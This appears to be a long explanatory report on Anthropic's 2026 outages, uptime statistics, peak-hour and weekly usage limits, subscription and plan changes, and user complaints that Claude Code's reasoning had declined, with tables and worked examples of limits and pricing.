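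The Economist's figure of 30 minutes of downtime a day in April is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own uptime percentages. On June 10, Anthropic's (2026) status page listed 98.82% uptime for Claude.ai over the previous 90 days, or about 25 hours of downtime. The Economist's figure would put 15 of those hours in April, which is possible. For the API, the page listed 99.17%, or 18 hours of downtime. If 15 of those hours fell in April, only three would be left for the other two months, which include the second half of March, when the API was at its worst. The Economist's figure is therefore almost certainly too high for the API alone. It may describe Claude.ai, or the time when any major product was failing.

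### Why the figures disagree

Anthropic publishes a separate uptime figure for each product. The first row below covers 30 days and comes from a screenshot in Alderson's post. The other rows cover 90 days each and come from the status page. In late August, that page showed better figures for all four products in the table (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period ending | Claude.ai | API | Claude Code | Claude for Government |
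|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 98.92% | 99.26% | 99.68% | no figure |
| June 10 | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% | 99.92% |
| August 26 | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% | 100.0% |

A login failure can stop Claude.ai while customers' programs keep using the API, because programs identify themselves with a key instead of logging in through the website. This probably explains much of the gap between Claude.ai and the API.

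Even within one product, faults rarely affect everybody. On June 5, errors began on several models at 15:08 UTC. Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, but Opus 4.5 took 2 hours and 21 minutes. On June 16, about one request in ten to the Sonnet and Opus models failed during the first 37 minutes of an incident, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The incident's entry stayed open for just over two hours. Those first 37 minutes count in full when measuring time with elevated errors, but as less than four minutes when weighted by the share of requests that failed.

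Anthropic's page also distinguishes degraded performance, partial outages and major outages, so its percentages depend on the weight given to each. Some faults may not count as downtime. For almost ten hours on April 22 and 23, the API returned lower-quality answers to some requests for output in a fixed format, although the requests succeeded.

The length of an entry is an even poorer measure. On April 25, Anthropic applied a fix 14 minutes after opening the last entry on Opus 4.7, then kept the entry open for three more hours to monitor the results. The three interruptions on April 24 lasted 11 minutes in total, but their entry was open for 53 minutes. Occasionally an entry is shorter than the failure it covers. IsDown lists the April 8 entry as lasting 8 minutes, but the login failure lasted 19.

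Monitoring companies that add up the time that incident entries stay open can report implausibly high downtime. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* at one point gave an uptime of 70.83% over 90 days, which would mean an average of seven hours of downtime a day. For June, Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) lists 365 hours with an open incident, about half the month. Anthropic's figure implies less than 14 hours of downtime for Claude.ai in the 90 days to August 26, which include all of June. The discrepancy is most likely due to entries that stayed open for days.

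Counts of incidents also differ between sources. StatusGator's *Claude Outage History* (2026) recorded 96 outages from January to about mid-May, while IsDown counted 159 incidents in 90 days around the same time. Figures from one source can show whether Claude was becoming more or less reliable, but comparisons between sources, or between Claude and a rival that a different company monitors, are much less informative.

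### Too few chips or faulty systems?

Anthropic blamed its reliability problems on growth. In the Amazon announcement, it wrote that growth at this pace placed "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and that rising consumer use had hurt reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. Anthropic was announcing a purchase of capacity, so it had a reason to attribute its problems to a lack of capacity. Still, it had little to gain from admitting that its service was unreliable, and the decline in uptime over the winter fits its account.

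Many people outside the company went further and blamed a shortage of computing power. According to Fortune, OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute. OpenAI, as a competitor, has an obvious interest in that explanation. Wade Foster, who runs the automation company Zapier and buys models from several suppliers, is a better source. In an extract from Lee's Bloomberg column *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Foster described the whole industry as short of compute and thought Anthropic was affected because it had bought much less than OpenAI. But he could see the service only from outside. Fortune (2026) later called Anthropic's growth "an infrastructure emergency" and linked it to the company's decision to rent a data center from Elon Musk.

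However, "infrastructure" covers more than AI chips. A login system runs on ordinary servers and databases. A rush of new users can overload it even while the chips that run the models have spare capacity, and adding chips would not fix the overload.

All six April login failures in the table began during Anthropic's peak hours, weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, which make up 18% of the week. Only five of the 16 April faults in particular models began in those hours, and about three would have done so by chance. If a chip shortage had caused most of the model faults, more of them should have come when demand was highest. Several began between 6 and 10 a.m. UTC, when it was night in America and morning in Europe.

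This evidence has weaknesses. The table is incomplete, and each model may run on its own group of chips, which can fill up while others have room. The login failures all began between about 7:30 and 10:40 a.m. California time, when Anthropic's engineers may have been starting work and releasing changes. Their timing therefore fits faulty updates as well as overloaded login systems.

The causes Anthropic published were technical faults rather than a lack of chips. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had high error rates on March 26 and 27, which the company traced to a network problem that disrupted communication between parts of its model-serving system. It moved the work to healthy machines, which suggests that it had some to spare or could take them from other uses. The startup crashes on April 25 came from a bad version of Claude Code. These two cases may not be typical of the unexplained ones, because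 a company may be more willing to describe a specific fault it has repaired than to say it ran out of capacity.

A fix made in 14 minutes suggests faulty software or settings, because new hardware can't be installed that fast, but it doesn't rule out overload. An overloaded service can also recover quickly without new chips, as one did when Lu and colleagues forcibly ended sessions in their experiment.

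Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter hostile to the AI industry, contrasted Claude for Government's 99.91% uptime with 98.79% elsewhere at Anthropic and blamed the difference on a lack of capacity. Later figures in the table of products confirm the gap. A service with a steady and limited number of users would avoid surges in consumer demand, but it may also receive fewer software changes, so the comparison cannot show that a lack of capacity was the cause.

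AI services had also been unreliable before spring 2026. Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both struggled to keep uptime above 99% over the previous year, while the three biggest cloud companies averaged about 99.97% in 2024. By Foster's account, OpenAI had bought far more compute than Anthropic, but its service was still unreliable.

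Rapid growth probably caused much of the unreliability, as Anthropic said. But some of it involved login and network systems, and the published record does not show that a shortage of AI chips caused any particular April outage. The shortage may have made recovery harder, since a company with idle chips can more easily move work away from a fault.

### Customers who moved

The best-documented departure is that of Retool, which makes software for building internal business tools. Its founder, David Hsu, told the Journal that he considered Opus 4.6 the best model for companies but had switched Retool's AI agent to an OpenAI model because Anthropic "has just been going down all the time".

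The Journal reported that other business customers were also switching, but didn't give a number. Amir Haghighat, a co-founder of the inference company Baseten, told the newspaper that an API with 98.95% uptime was "not normal" and compared it with payment and database services, which customers expect to work almost all the time. Baseten sells a service for running other models, so it stood to gain from customers' dissatisfaction. Foster said that Zapier often changes models for several reasons, including reliability. He also recalled that Claude Design, another Anthropic product, had failed just as he was finishing a presentation.

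Not every customer who left did so because of the outages. According to Palazzolo, in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex’s Comeback*, many developers moved from Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex because it had become better at long and complex tasks. Some users who announced on social media that they were canceling Claude complained about the quality of its answers.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue doubled between February and April, when the API was least reliable, so whatever it lost was small compared with what it gained. But the revenue figures don't measure how much faster it might have grown with a dependable service. Some customers may also have stayed because leaving was difficult. A company like Retool can send its requests to another API, but changing models is harder for a company whose staff have built their work around Claude Code.

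### From May to December

Reliability did not improve immediately after April. Between May 27 and June 9, at least one incident was open every day except June 4, so "daily outages" describes early June better than April. June 1 had five incidents. Pingoru's monthly counts peaked in July and then fell sharply.

| Month | All incidents | Incidents affecting Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| April | 49 | 36 |
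| May | 41 | 36 |
| June | 48 | 43 |
| July | 54 | 44 |
| August | 26 | 22 |
| September | 13 | 9 |
| October 1 to 25 | 13 | 9 |

These counts are approximate. Pingoru's list for August omits at least three incidents that appear on Anthropic's page, including almost three hours of errors on several models on August 24. But a few omissions would not explain a fall from 54 incidents to 13.

Anthropic's uptime figures began to improve before its incident counts did. Average downtime for Claude.ai was 17 minutes a day in the 90 days to June 10 and nine in the 90 days to August 26. The second period included June and July, when incidents were most frequent, so the typical incident must have been shorter or affected fewer people. For the API, the average fell from 12 minutes a day to about eight.

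Anthropic gained new computing capacity during this period. In April, it expected its Amazon agreement to provide useful amounts within three months, and in May it began renting from SpaceX. If a shortage of chips had been the only problem, incidents should have started to decline before late July. New models may have delayed the improvement. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) first lists a fault in Opus 5 on July 25, and more on each of the next two days. A launch brings both a burst of demand and a lot of new software, so either could have caused these faults.

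The kinds of faults also changed. At least 15 incidents affecting particular models began in April. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* (2026) lists four for September. Most of September's 112 hours with an open incident came from one fault, recorded in Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), in which a Windows update stopped Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, from running commands on users' computers. In October, a fault in the pages where customers check their usage stayed open for more than six days and accounted for about 148 of the month's 165 hours with an open incident. Requests to the API worked normally during that fault.

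The new capacity probably helped reduce model errors, but the two changes did not coincide closely enough to show how much. Better software and stricter limits on users can also prevent overload. The improvement does not mean that the shortage had ended, since Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity from cloud providers in the autumn, according to its prospectus.

Serious outages still happened. On September 29, all of Anthropic's main products had errors for an hour from 14:00 UTC. Engineers dealt with the first fault after 36 minutes, but a second one stopped many people from logging in or starting new chats, and some messages sent in that hour may have been lost. On August 28, a fault at a cloud provider had disrupted Claude Cowork and the web version of Claude Code for about three hours. Depending on other companies' data centers can lead to such failures, and buying more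 capacity from them does not remove the risk.

The monthly counts stop on October 25, so they cannot show whether the improvement lasted to the end of the year. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) describes a later incident unrelated to the models. For 74 minutes, purchased credits were slow to reach customers' accounts, and some people who had paid could not use Claude.

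## Anthropic's peak-hour limits and subscription changes

Apart from its outages, Anthropic deliberately restricted customers' use of Claude through usage limits, which it changed several times from March 2026 onward. At the time, individuals could use Claude free with a smaller allowance or pay $20 a month for the Pro plan, $100 for Max 5x or $200 for Max 20x. Each plan had a flat fee, so a subscriber who used a tenth of the allowance paid as much as one who used all of it.

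### How the two limits work together

Paid plans have a session limit and a weekly limit. A session begins with the subscriber's first message, and the session allowance refills in full five hours later, according to Anthropic's help page. The weekly allowance refills at a fixed day and time that the company assigns to each account. Chats, the desktop app and Claude Code all draw on the same allowances. Long conversations, larger models and longer reasoning use them up faster.

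A subscriber can work only while some of both allowances remains. Someone who uses up the session allowance at 10 a.m. may have to wait until noon, while someone who uses up the weekly allowance on Thursday may have to wait until Monday. To continue sooner, they can move to a bigger plan or buy credits for extra usage, which Anthropic bills at API rates.

A week contains more than 33 five-hour periods, so with only a session limit, a program running day and night could use 33 full session allowances. If there were only a weekly limit, every subscriber could use up the week's allowance on Monday morning, when the chips are busy.

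Anthropic added the weekly limit in August 2025. The company wrote in an announcement, reposted by the programmer Willison (2025), that some customers were running Claude Code around the clock and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan. It expected the new limit to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

Anthropic describes its allowances as multiples of the Pro plan and shows each subscriber a usage meter, but does not state the allowances in tokens. The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* called the limits "opaque". When a meter began to move faster, the subscriber could not easily tell whether Anthropic had cut the allowance, the work had grown or the software had a bug.

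### Double allowance outside peak hours

In its first change of the spring, Anthropic doubled the session allowance outside peak hours from March 13 to 28. It defined peak hours as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), the offer covered the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans but not Enterprise, and the extra usage did not count toward weekly limits. The help page and a later announcement give GMT times for the peak hours that differ by an hour, so Pacific time is the safer reference.

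Chips idle at night cost nearly as much as busy ones, so the offer was a cheap way to reward people for moving their work. It didn't yet penalize anyone who kept working during busy hours.

How easily people could avoid those hours depended on where they lived. The peak period covered five hours of a nine-to-five workday in New York and two in San Francisco. After European clocks went forward on March 29, it covered four hours in London and three in Berlin. In Delhi and Tokyo, it fell entirely outside the workday.

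### Faster-draining sessions from March 26

On March 26, two days before the offer ended, Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, announced on X that users on the Free, Pro and Max plans would now use up their session limits faster at peak hours. He said the change was "to manage growing demand for Claude". Weekly limits stayed the same.

About 7% of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before, according to posts quoted in TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). Pro subscribers were the most likely to be affected. PiunikaWeb reported that the share was only about 2% on Max 20x. Shihipar advised running large background jobs off-peak.

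Anthropic did not publish how much faster sessions would drain, so this example uses an invented rate of one and a half times normal. A subscriber starts at 8 a.m. Pacific time and does work that normally uses 20% of the session allowance per hour.

| Pacific time | Allowance used before March 26 | Allowance used after March 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 0% | 0% |
| 9 a.m. | 20% | 30% |
| 10 a.m. | 40% | 60% |
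| 11 a.m. | 60% | 90% |
| 11:30 a.m. | 70% | 100%, work stops |
| 1 p.m. | 100%, new session begins | New session begins |

Before the change, the allowance lasted exactly five hours. Now 90% of it is gone when the peak ends at 11, and the remaining 10% lasts another half hour at the normal rate. The subscriber then waits 90 minutes for the allowance to reset. If usage still counts toward the weekly limit at the normal rate, the shorter morning uses 30% less of the weekly allowance than before, and the subscriber can use the difference in an evening or on a weekend.

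The subscriber could also avoid the wait by sending one short message at 6 a.m. A session starts with the first message, so the allowance would refill at 11. The morning's work would have used 90% of the first allowance by then, and a full one would be available for the rest of the day.

With the same hours and the same invented rate, a lighter user who had been using 60% of the allowance would now use 78% and still not run out. Only people who had been using more than about 77% would newly run out, which is why a large increase in the drain rate could affect so few people.

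But the 7% excludes subscribers who were already running out of allowance. They reached their existing limit sooner, and they were probably the people who depended on Claude most. The figure therefore understates how many people lost working time.

It is also a poor measure of how much computing power the change freed, since a few heavy users can account for a large part of the load. Anthropic gave no figure for the amount freed.

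### Complaints about notice

*Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, by the hobbyist pforret, dates the first reports of fast-draining sessions to around March 23. Some Max subscribers saw their meters jump from 52% to 91% within minutes. Anthropic announced the change days later but did not say when it had taken effect, so it is unclear whether the change caused the early complaints.

Customers complained that they were getting less for the same price and that Anthropic had not told them properly. TechRadar pointed out that the company had announced the temporary bonus on the official Claude account, but the cut on an engineer's personal account. People who didn't follow the engineer could easily miss the news. One subscriber called the change a rug pull, and another canceled after a week without an explanation.

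Shihipar acknowledged that the change was frustrating and admitted having been too sharp with one critic. The engineer replied mainly that weekly limits had not changed and that Anthropic was investing in efficiency. On its current help page, Anthropic reserves the right to adjust limits at its discretion to manage capacity and does not guarantee uninterrupted service.

The point about weekly limits is only a partial answer. A subscriber who can work at any hour loses almost nothing, but the one in the example, who works only in the morning, loses 90 minutes a day, or seven and a half hours over a working week, and may never use the weekly allowance this saves. The critics were right about notice. Anthropic had published a help page with exact dates for a two-week bonus and could have done the same for the cut.

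### The April explanation

Complaints continued after the announcement, and in early April Lydia Hallie, a product lead at Anthropic, posted the results of an investigation. She said the main causes were the tighter peak-hour limits and sessions whose context had grown toward the new million-token maximum. The company had fixed some bugs, but none had led to wrong charges, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. Anthropic had also made Claude Code more efficient and added warnings to the product.

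Hallie advised Pro subscribers to use Sonnet 4.6 instead of Opus 4.6, which used up their allowance about twice as fast. Other tips were to lower the effort setting, limit context size, and start a new session instead of resuming one idle for about an hour.

The last tip follows from caching. After a long pause, a conversation's cache is gone, so the chips have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. If Anthropic's meter reflects the roughly eightfold gap between fresh and cached prices on OpenRouter, one message to a 500,000-token conversation after a long pause would use as much allowance as nearly eight messages sent while it was active. A few such messages could explain some of the sudden jumps.

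A user claimed that two caching bugs made some tokens cost up to 20 times too much. Anthropic investigated and denied any overcharging, but nobody outside the company could check this without knowing how it measured usage.

Another likely cause was the end of the March offer. On March 29, off-peak session limits returned to normal, which was half of what subscribers had had for the previous two weeks. According to pforret, developers had similarly complained of sharply lower limits in January, after a one-week holiday doubling ended. Subscribers judge an allowance by what they had recently, so the standard plan looks worse after each bonus ends.

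The explanation was poorly received. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected replies that accused Anthropic of blaming its customers. In one of them, the podcaster Alex Volkov summed up the advice as "you're holding it wrong". The tips were technically sound, but following them meant that people who had paid for the best model would use it less.

### The end of subscription access for OpenClaw

Anthropic next restricted third-party software. Customers had been able to run OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on a Claude subscription, using the same allowances as Claude Code. On the evening of Friday, April 3, Anthropic emailed users that this would stop at noon Pacific time the next day, according to *Anthropic essentially bans OpenClaw from Claude by making subscribers pay extra* (Peters, 2026). The rule applied to all "third-party harnesses", meaning outside programs that give a model its tools and run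 it in a loop.

People could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid by the token, either through extra usage on their subscription or through the API. Anthropic gave each subscriber a one-time credit equal to a month's fee and offered discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way these tools were used, and that with limited capacity it was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API. According to VentureBeat (2026), he also argued that outside agents used computing power less efficiently. Anthropic designs Claude Code to reuse cached text as often as possible, while outside agents often sent text that the chips had to process again, so the same task could take much more computing power in OpenClaw.

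OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, saw a different motive. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed software before shutting out open-source tools. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, said that talks with Anthropic had delayed the cut-off by only a week. Both sides therefore had reasons to present the decision in their own favor.

The capacity argument is credible, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic banned a type of software. Anthropic could have counted uncached text more heavily against the allowance, whatever program sent it, so that an inefficient agent would have run out early at no extra cost to the company. Banning outside tools saved capacity and also gave people a reason to use Claude Code, and Anthropic probably wanted both.

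Some published figures exaggerate the cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices, and that an estimated 135,000 copies were running. If every copy had used even $1,000 a day, the total would have been about $49 billion a year, well above Anthropic's entire run-rate revenue at the time. The daily figure can describe only extreme cases, because many copies ran on other companies' models or sat idle most of the day, and the weekly limit capped what any subscriber could use.

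### Why flat fees fail when agents run all day

A flat fee works when most customers use much less than they could. Chatbot use is naturally limited because a person has to type each question and read each answer. An agent can work while its owner is asleep, and on a flat plan the owner pays nothing extra for the additional tokens.

Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them chat and each use $8 worth of computing power. The other five run agents all day and use $300 worth each. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $2,260, so it loses $260 a month although 95% of its customers are profitable.

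It could raise the fee to $23, which would just cover the cost if everyone stayed. But light users have the least reason to stay. If 20 of them leave, income falls to $1,840 while costs fall only to $2,100, so it loses money again, this time $260. Each further increase would drive out more of the customers whose fees subsidize the rest.

A cap works better. If each subscriber can use at most $100 worth of computing power, total cost falls to $1,260 and the provider has $740 left over without changing the price. The cap affects only five customers. These figures are invented, but they show why Anthropic chose a weekly limit that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

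Reports of people getting thousands of dollars of Claude usage for $200 usually value the tokens at API prices, which include Anthropic's profit. When Anthropic has spare chips, serving those tokens costs it less. In a shortage, the API price is closer to the true cost, because each token used by a flat-rate agent is one Anthropic cannot sell to a developer. A plan that Anthropic could afford when it had spare chips can therefore become very expensive in a shortage, even if subscribers' usage stays the same.

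Evans compared Anthropic to AT&T in the late 2000s, when iPhone owners with flat-rate data plans overloaded its network. Evans expected AI companies, like phone companies, to end up selling a range of flat-rate bundles for different kinds of customer. Anthropic already had several bundles, and in April it was finding out that it had set the boundaries between them in the wrong places.

### Limits, metered billing and peak prices

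A weekly limit controls the total cost of serving a subscriber, but not when they use the service. A session limit spreads out use, but it is the same at 8 a.m., when all the chips are in use, as at midnight, when some are idle. With either limit, customers always know their bill in advance, but their work stops when the allowance runs out, however urgent it is.

Metered billing lets work continue, makes people who use more pay more, and discourages waste. But the bill is hard to predict, especially for agents, whose token use varies widely even on the same task. And if the price is the same at all hours, it gives nobody a reason to avoid the peak.

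Peak pricing directly addresses the timing of demand. Anthropic's March change was a mild form of it, in which peak use took more of a subscriber's allowance instead of costing more money. The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) compared the change to a power company asking residents to save electricity so that it can prevent a blackout. The purpose is similar, but a household on a peak tariff pays more for every unit, whereas a light Claude user paid nothing extra and had no reason to change.

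The March change also didn't apply to customers who paid by the token. A company using the API could send as many requests at 8 a.m. as its contract allowed, at the usual price. In effect, Anthropic moved peak-hour capacity from subscribers to customers who paid more when they used more. Charging everyone more at peak hours would have spread the burden more evenly, but many companies can't move their work to the night, and they were the customers Anthropic least wanted to lose.

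The fairest arrangement for an individual subscriber is probably a flat fee for ordinary use, a cap that stops a few people from using up the capacity, and metered credits for work that cannot wait. Anthropic was close to this by the end of April, but its credits cost no more at peak hours, so someone willing to pay could still add to the load at the busiest times.

### A few hours without Claude Code on Pro

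Around April 21, Anthropic's pricing page stopped listing Claude Code as part of the $20 Pro plan. New customers who wanted the coding agent would apparently have to buy Max 5x, which cost five times as much. Willison could find no announcement of the change.

After people noticed, Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, described the change as a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and said that existing subscribers were unaffected. But, as The Decoder reported, the company had changed its public pricing page and help pages for every visitor, not just those in the test. Anthropic restored the old page within hours.

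No existing subscriber's plan changed, but the episode showed that Anthropic was considering whether $20 was enough to charge a customer who used an agent. It came less than three weeks after the OpenClaw cut-off and gave subscribers another reason to doubt that the company would warn them about the next change.

### The reversal of May 6

On May 6, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's session limits for Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. It also raised the API's limits for Opus models and ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code limits for Pro and Max subscribers, which it had announced just under six weeks earlier. Anthropic attributed these changes to its recent deals for computing capacity, especially a new lease of a SpaceX data center. On stage that day, chief executive Dario Amodei presented the SpaceX deal as a way to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according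 to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

This is the clearest evidence that a shortage of computing power caused the peak-hour limits. If Anthropic had only wanted to push subscribers toward more expensive plans, new chips would have given it no reason to lift the limits. However, the higher limits took effect immediately, while the new capacity was due within the month. The company may already have had some spare chips, or it may have accepted a few weeks of risk to have good news for its developer conference.

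The reversal covered only Claude Code, though many headlines suggested it was broader. The March change had covered every use of Claude on the affected plans, and Anthropic didn't mention free users or ordinary chats when it announced the reversal. By November its help page no longer indicated that limits depended on the time of day, so the peak-hour reduction had probably ended for everyone by then, but the company does not appear to have announced when.

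Anthropic also left the weekly limit unchanged when it doubled the session limit. Subscribers could now do twice as much in one session, but a weekly allowance that had covered, say, eight full sessions now covered four. People who worked in short bursts gained a lot, while those who ran agents all day gained almost nothing until the following week.

### Higher weekly limits and a change that never came

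On May 13, Anthropic raised the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50%. In the invented example, the limit would rise from four full sessions to six. The increase applied to Pro, Max and Team plans and some Enterprise seats, but not to chats or Claude Cowork.

Sources give different end dates for the Claude Code weekly limits promotion because Anthropic extended it. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gives July 19 as the last day. Based on that date, The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* predicted that weekly limits would fall by a third on July 20. The later version of Anthropic's page, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), gives August 31. A separate offer for a new model, Claude Fable 5, ended on July 19.

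In May the company also announced new terms for outside agents. From June 15, each paid plan would include a separate monthly credit for agents and automated scripts, worth $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x. Anthropic would charge usage against the credit at API prices, and unused credit would expire at the end of the month. These terms were better for OpenClaw users than the April ban.

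The plan was a cut for people who used outside tools that had kept their access to subscriptions by working through Claude Code or the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned customers who used agents heavily that their costs would rise a lot. Theo Browne, a developer with a large YouTube audience, put the cut at a factor of 25 for people who used such tools. Ben Hylak, who co-founded a company that monitors agents, thought the plan was either silly or a sign of how short of chips Anthropic was.

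On June 15, the day the credits were due to begin, Anthropic paused the plan. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), scripts and third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits. The notice did not include a reason or mention OpenClaw, so it is unclear how much of the April ban remained. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max and Team plans without removing the subscription access.

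In April Anthropic treated outside agents as too expensive for any subscription, but from June it let at least some of them run on one. New capacity may have made this affordable. The reaction to the May plan may also have mattered, since the developers who objected could switch to a competitor.

### Limits for Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 uses up an allowance faster than other Claude models. During the offer that ended on July 19, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it at no extra cost. Anthropic had planned to remove the model from all subscriptions after that, but later decided to keep it in the more expensive plans.

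From July 20, Max subscribers and companies with premium Team seats could still spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Pro subscribers and companies with standard Team seats had to pay for it with usage credits. According to The Decoder, Pro subscribers received a one-time $100 credit to soften the change, which was five times their monthly fee but would not last long at API prices.

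The half was a cap within the normal weekly allowance, so a Max subscriber who reached the cap had only the other half left for all other models.

According to Android Authority, Anthropic said that demand for Fable 5 had been unexpectedly high and that it was still investing in capacity. The Decoder thought Anthropic kept the model in subscriptions at all because of competition, as OpenAI had just released a model of similar ability at a third of the cost. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage could lead Anthropic to restrict an expensive model while a cheaper rival discouraged it from doing so for the customers who pay most.

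Anthropic later applied the same rules to Fable 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the rules were still in force at the start of December, apart from some temporary extra usage after Fable 5.2 launched. So seven months after Anthropic reversed the peak-hour limits, a $20 subscription no longer included its most demanding public models.

### Max 20x becomes Ultra

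On October 30, Anthropic renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra. It also removed the session limit for verified Ultra subscribers. The removal took effect immediately for most existing subscribers, while newer accounts could remain under the limit for a time, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Prices and weekly allowances did not change.

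The table gives the terms after the renaming, with allowances as multiples of Pro's. The allowances come from Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* and 梦瑶's Chinese report on Ultra, *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封* (2026).

| Plan | Monthly price | Session allowance | Weekly allowance | Fable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | 1 | Usage credits only |
| Max | $100 | 5 | 5 | Up to half of the weekly allowance |
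| Ultra | $200 | No limit once verified | 10 | Up to half of the weekly allowance |

The "20x" in the old name had described only the session allowance. Over a week, the $200 plan gave ten times as much usage as the $20 Pro plan, and the $100 Max plan gave five times as much. The more expensive plans therefore offered longer uninterrupted work and access to Fable, but no bulk discount on weekly usage.

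The gap had once been wider. According to pforret's timeline, when weekly limits began in 2025, Pro subscribers could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model, and Max 20x subscribers could expect 240 to 480, only six times as many. The new name contains no number, but a customer who had read "20x" in the old one as a promise about the whole month would have received far less than expected. The lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising of the Max plans concerns this kind of misunderstanding.

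## Complaints that Claude Code had got worse

While Anthropic was rationing Claude, many customers came to believe it was also giving them a worse product. Users on X, GitHub and Reddit complained that Claude Code ignored instructions, gave up on tasks and made careless mistakes. Some called the model "nerfed", a gaming term for deliberately weakened. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), many suspected that Anthropic was cutting costs or saving chips for Mythos, a more powerful model it was still testing.

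Critics accused Anthropic of altering the model, and of altering the default settings or the software around it, to save computing power. Anthropic has admitted that changes to the settings and software lowered quality. There is no good evidence that it altered the model. The motive is harder to establish, because a change that saves computing power can also be a reasonable product decision.

### Why less reasoning saves computing power

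Before Claude answers or calls a tool, it can write out intermediate reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking. Thinking consists of tokens like any other output, so it occupies chips and uses up a subscriber's allowance. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls roughly how much the model thinks. With less thinking, answers come sooner and use fewer tokens, but the model has fewer chances to correct a mistake or identify another file it should read first.

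The hypothetical agent described earlier starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 20 steps, so with good caching the chips process 48,000 new tokens. If lower effort removes 500 tokens of thinking from each step, the total falls by about a fifth, to 38,500. But if the agent then needs seven more steps to repair its mistakes, the total rises to 49,000, slightly more than before effort was lowered.

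A company might lower the effort setting because customers dislike waiting, even if it has plenty of idle chips, or because it is short of chips and wants to serve more people. Either way, customers see faster answers and more mistakes.

### The Laurenzo analysis

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. On April 2 she filed an issue on GitHub saying that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, whose own version is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, mostly from work on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for chips.

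The files record every tool call, so Vanik could count how often Claude read files before changing them. The records also show when the user pressed a key to interrupt Claude.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

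Claude read much less before editing, and the user stopped it more often. Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", became more than twice as common.

Measuring the thinking itself was harder, because Claude Code stopped showing it in early March. Each block of thinking still came with a string called a signature. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, their lengths were closely related, with a correlation of 0.97. Vanik used this relationship to estimate the length of the hidden blocks. The median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month and 560 at the start of March. It was about 600 after March 12, when all thinking was hidden.

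Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub that hiding the thinking changed only the display. Vanik's estimates support this, since their median barely changed when the text disappeared. According to VentureBeat, Cherny pointed to two other changes. On February 9, Opus 4.6 had begun using adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it thinks, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium.

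### What the logs could not show

The logs came from one programmer and contain no fixed task repeated under the same conditions, so a change in the programmer's work could explain part of the shift. The number of files Claude read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first three days of data to 6.3 the next week, before adaptive thinking began. The baseline also starts before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it may include data from two models.

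Claude itself wrote the analysis, and some of its claims are weak. For example, the claim that API requests rose 80-fold from February to March while the number of prompts hardly changed relies on a February count that must be incomplete. It lists only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and every prompt needs at least one request. The programmer had also moved from a few parallel sessions to ten or more.

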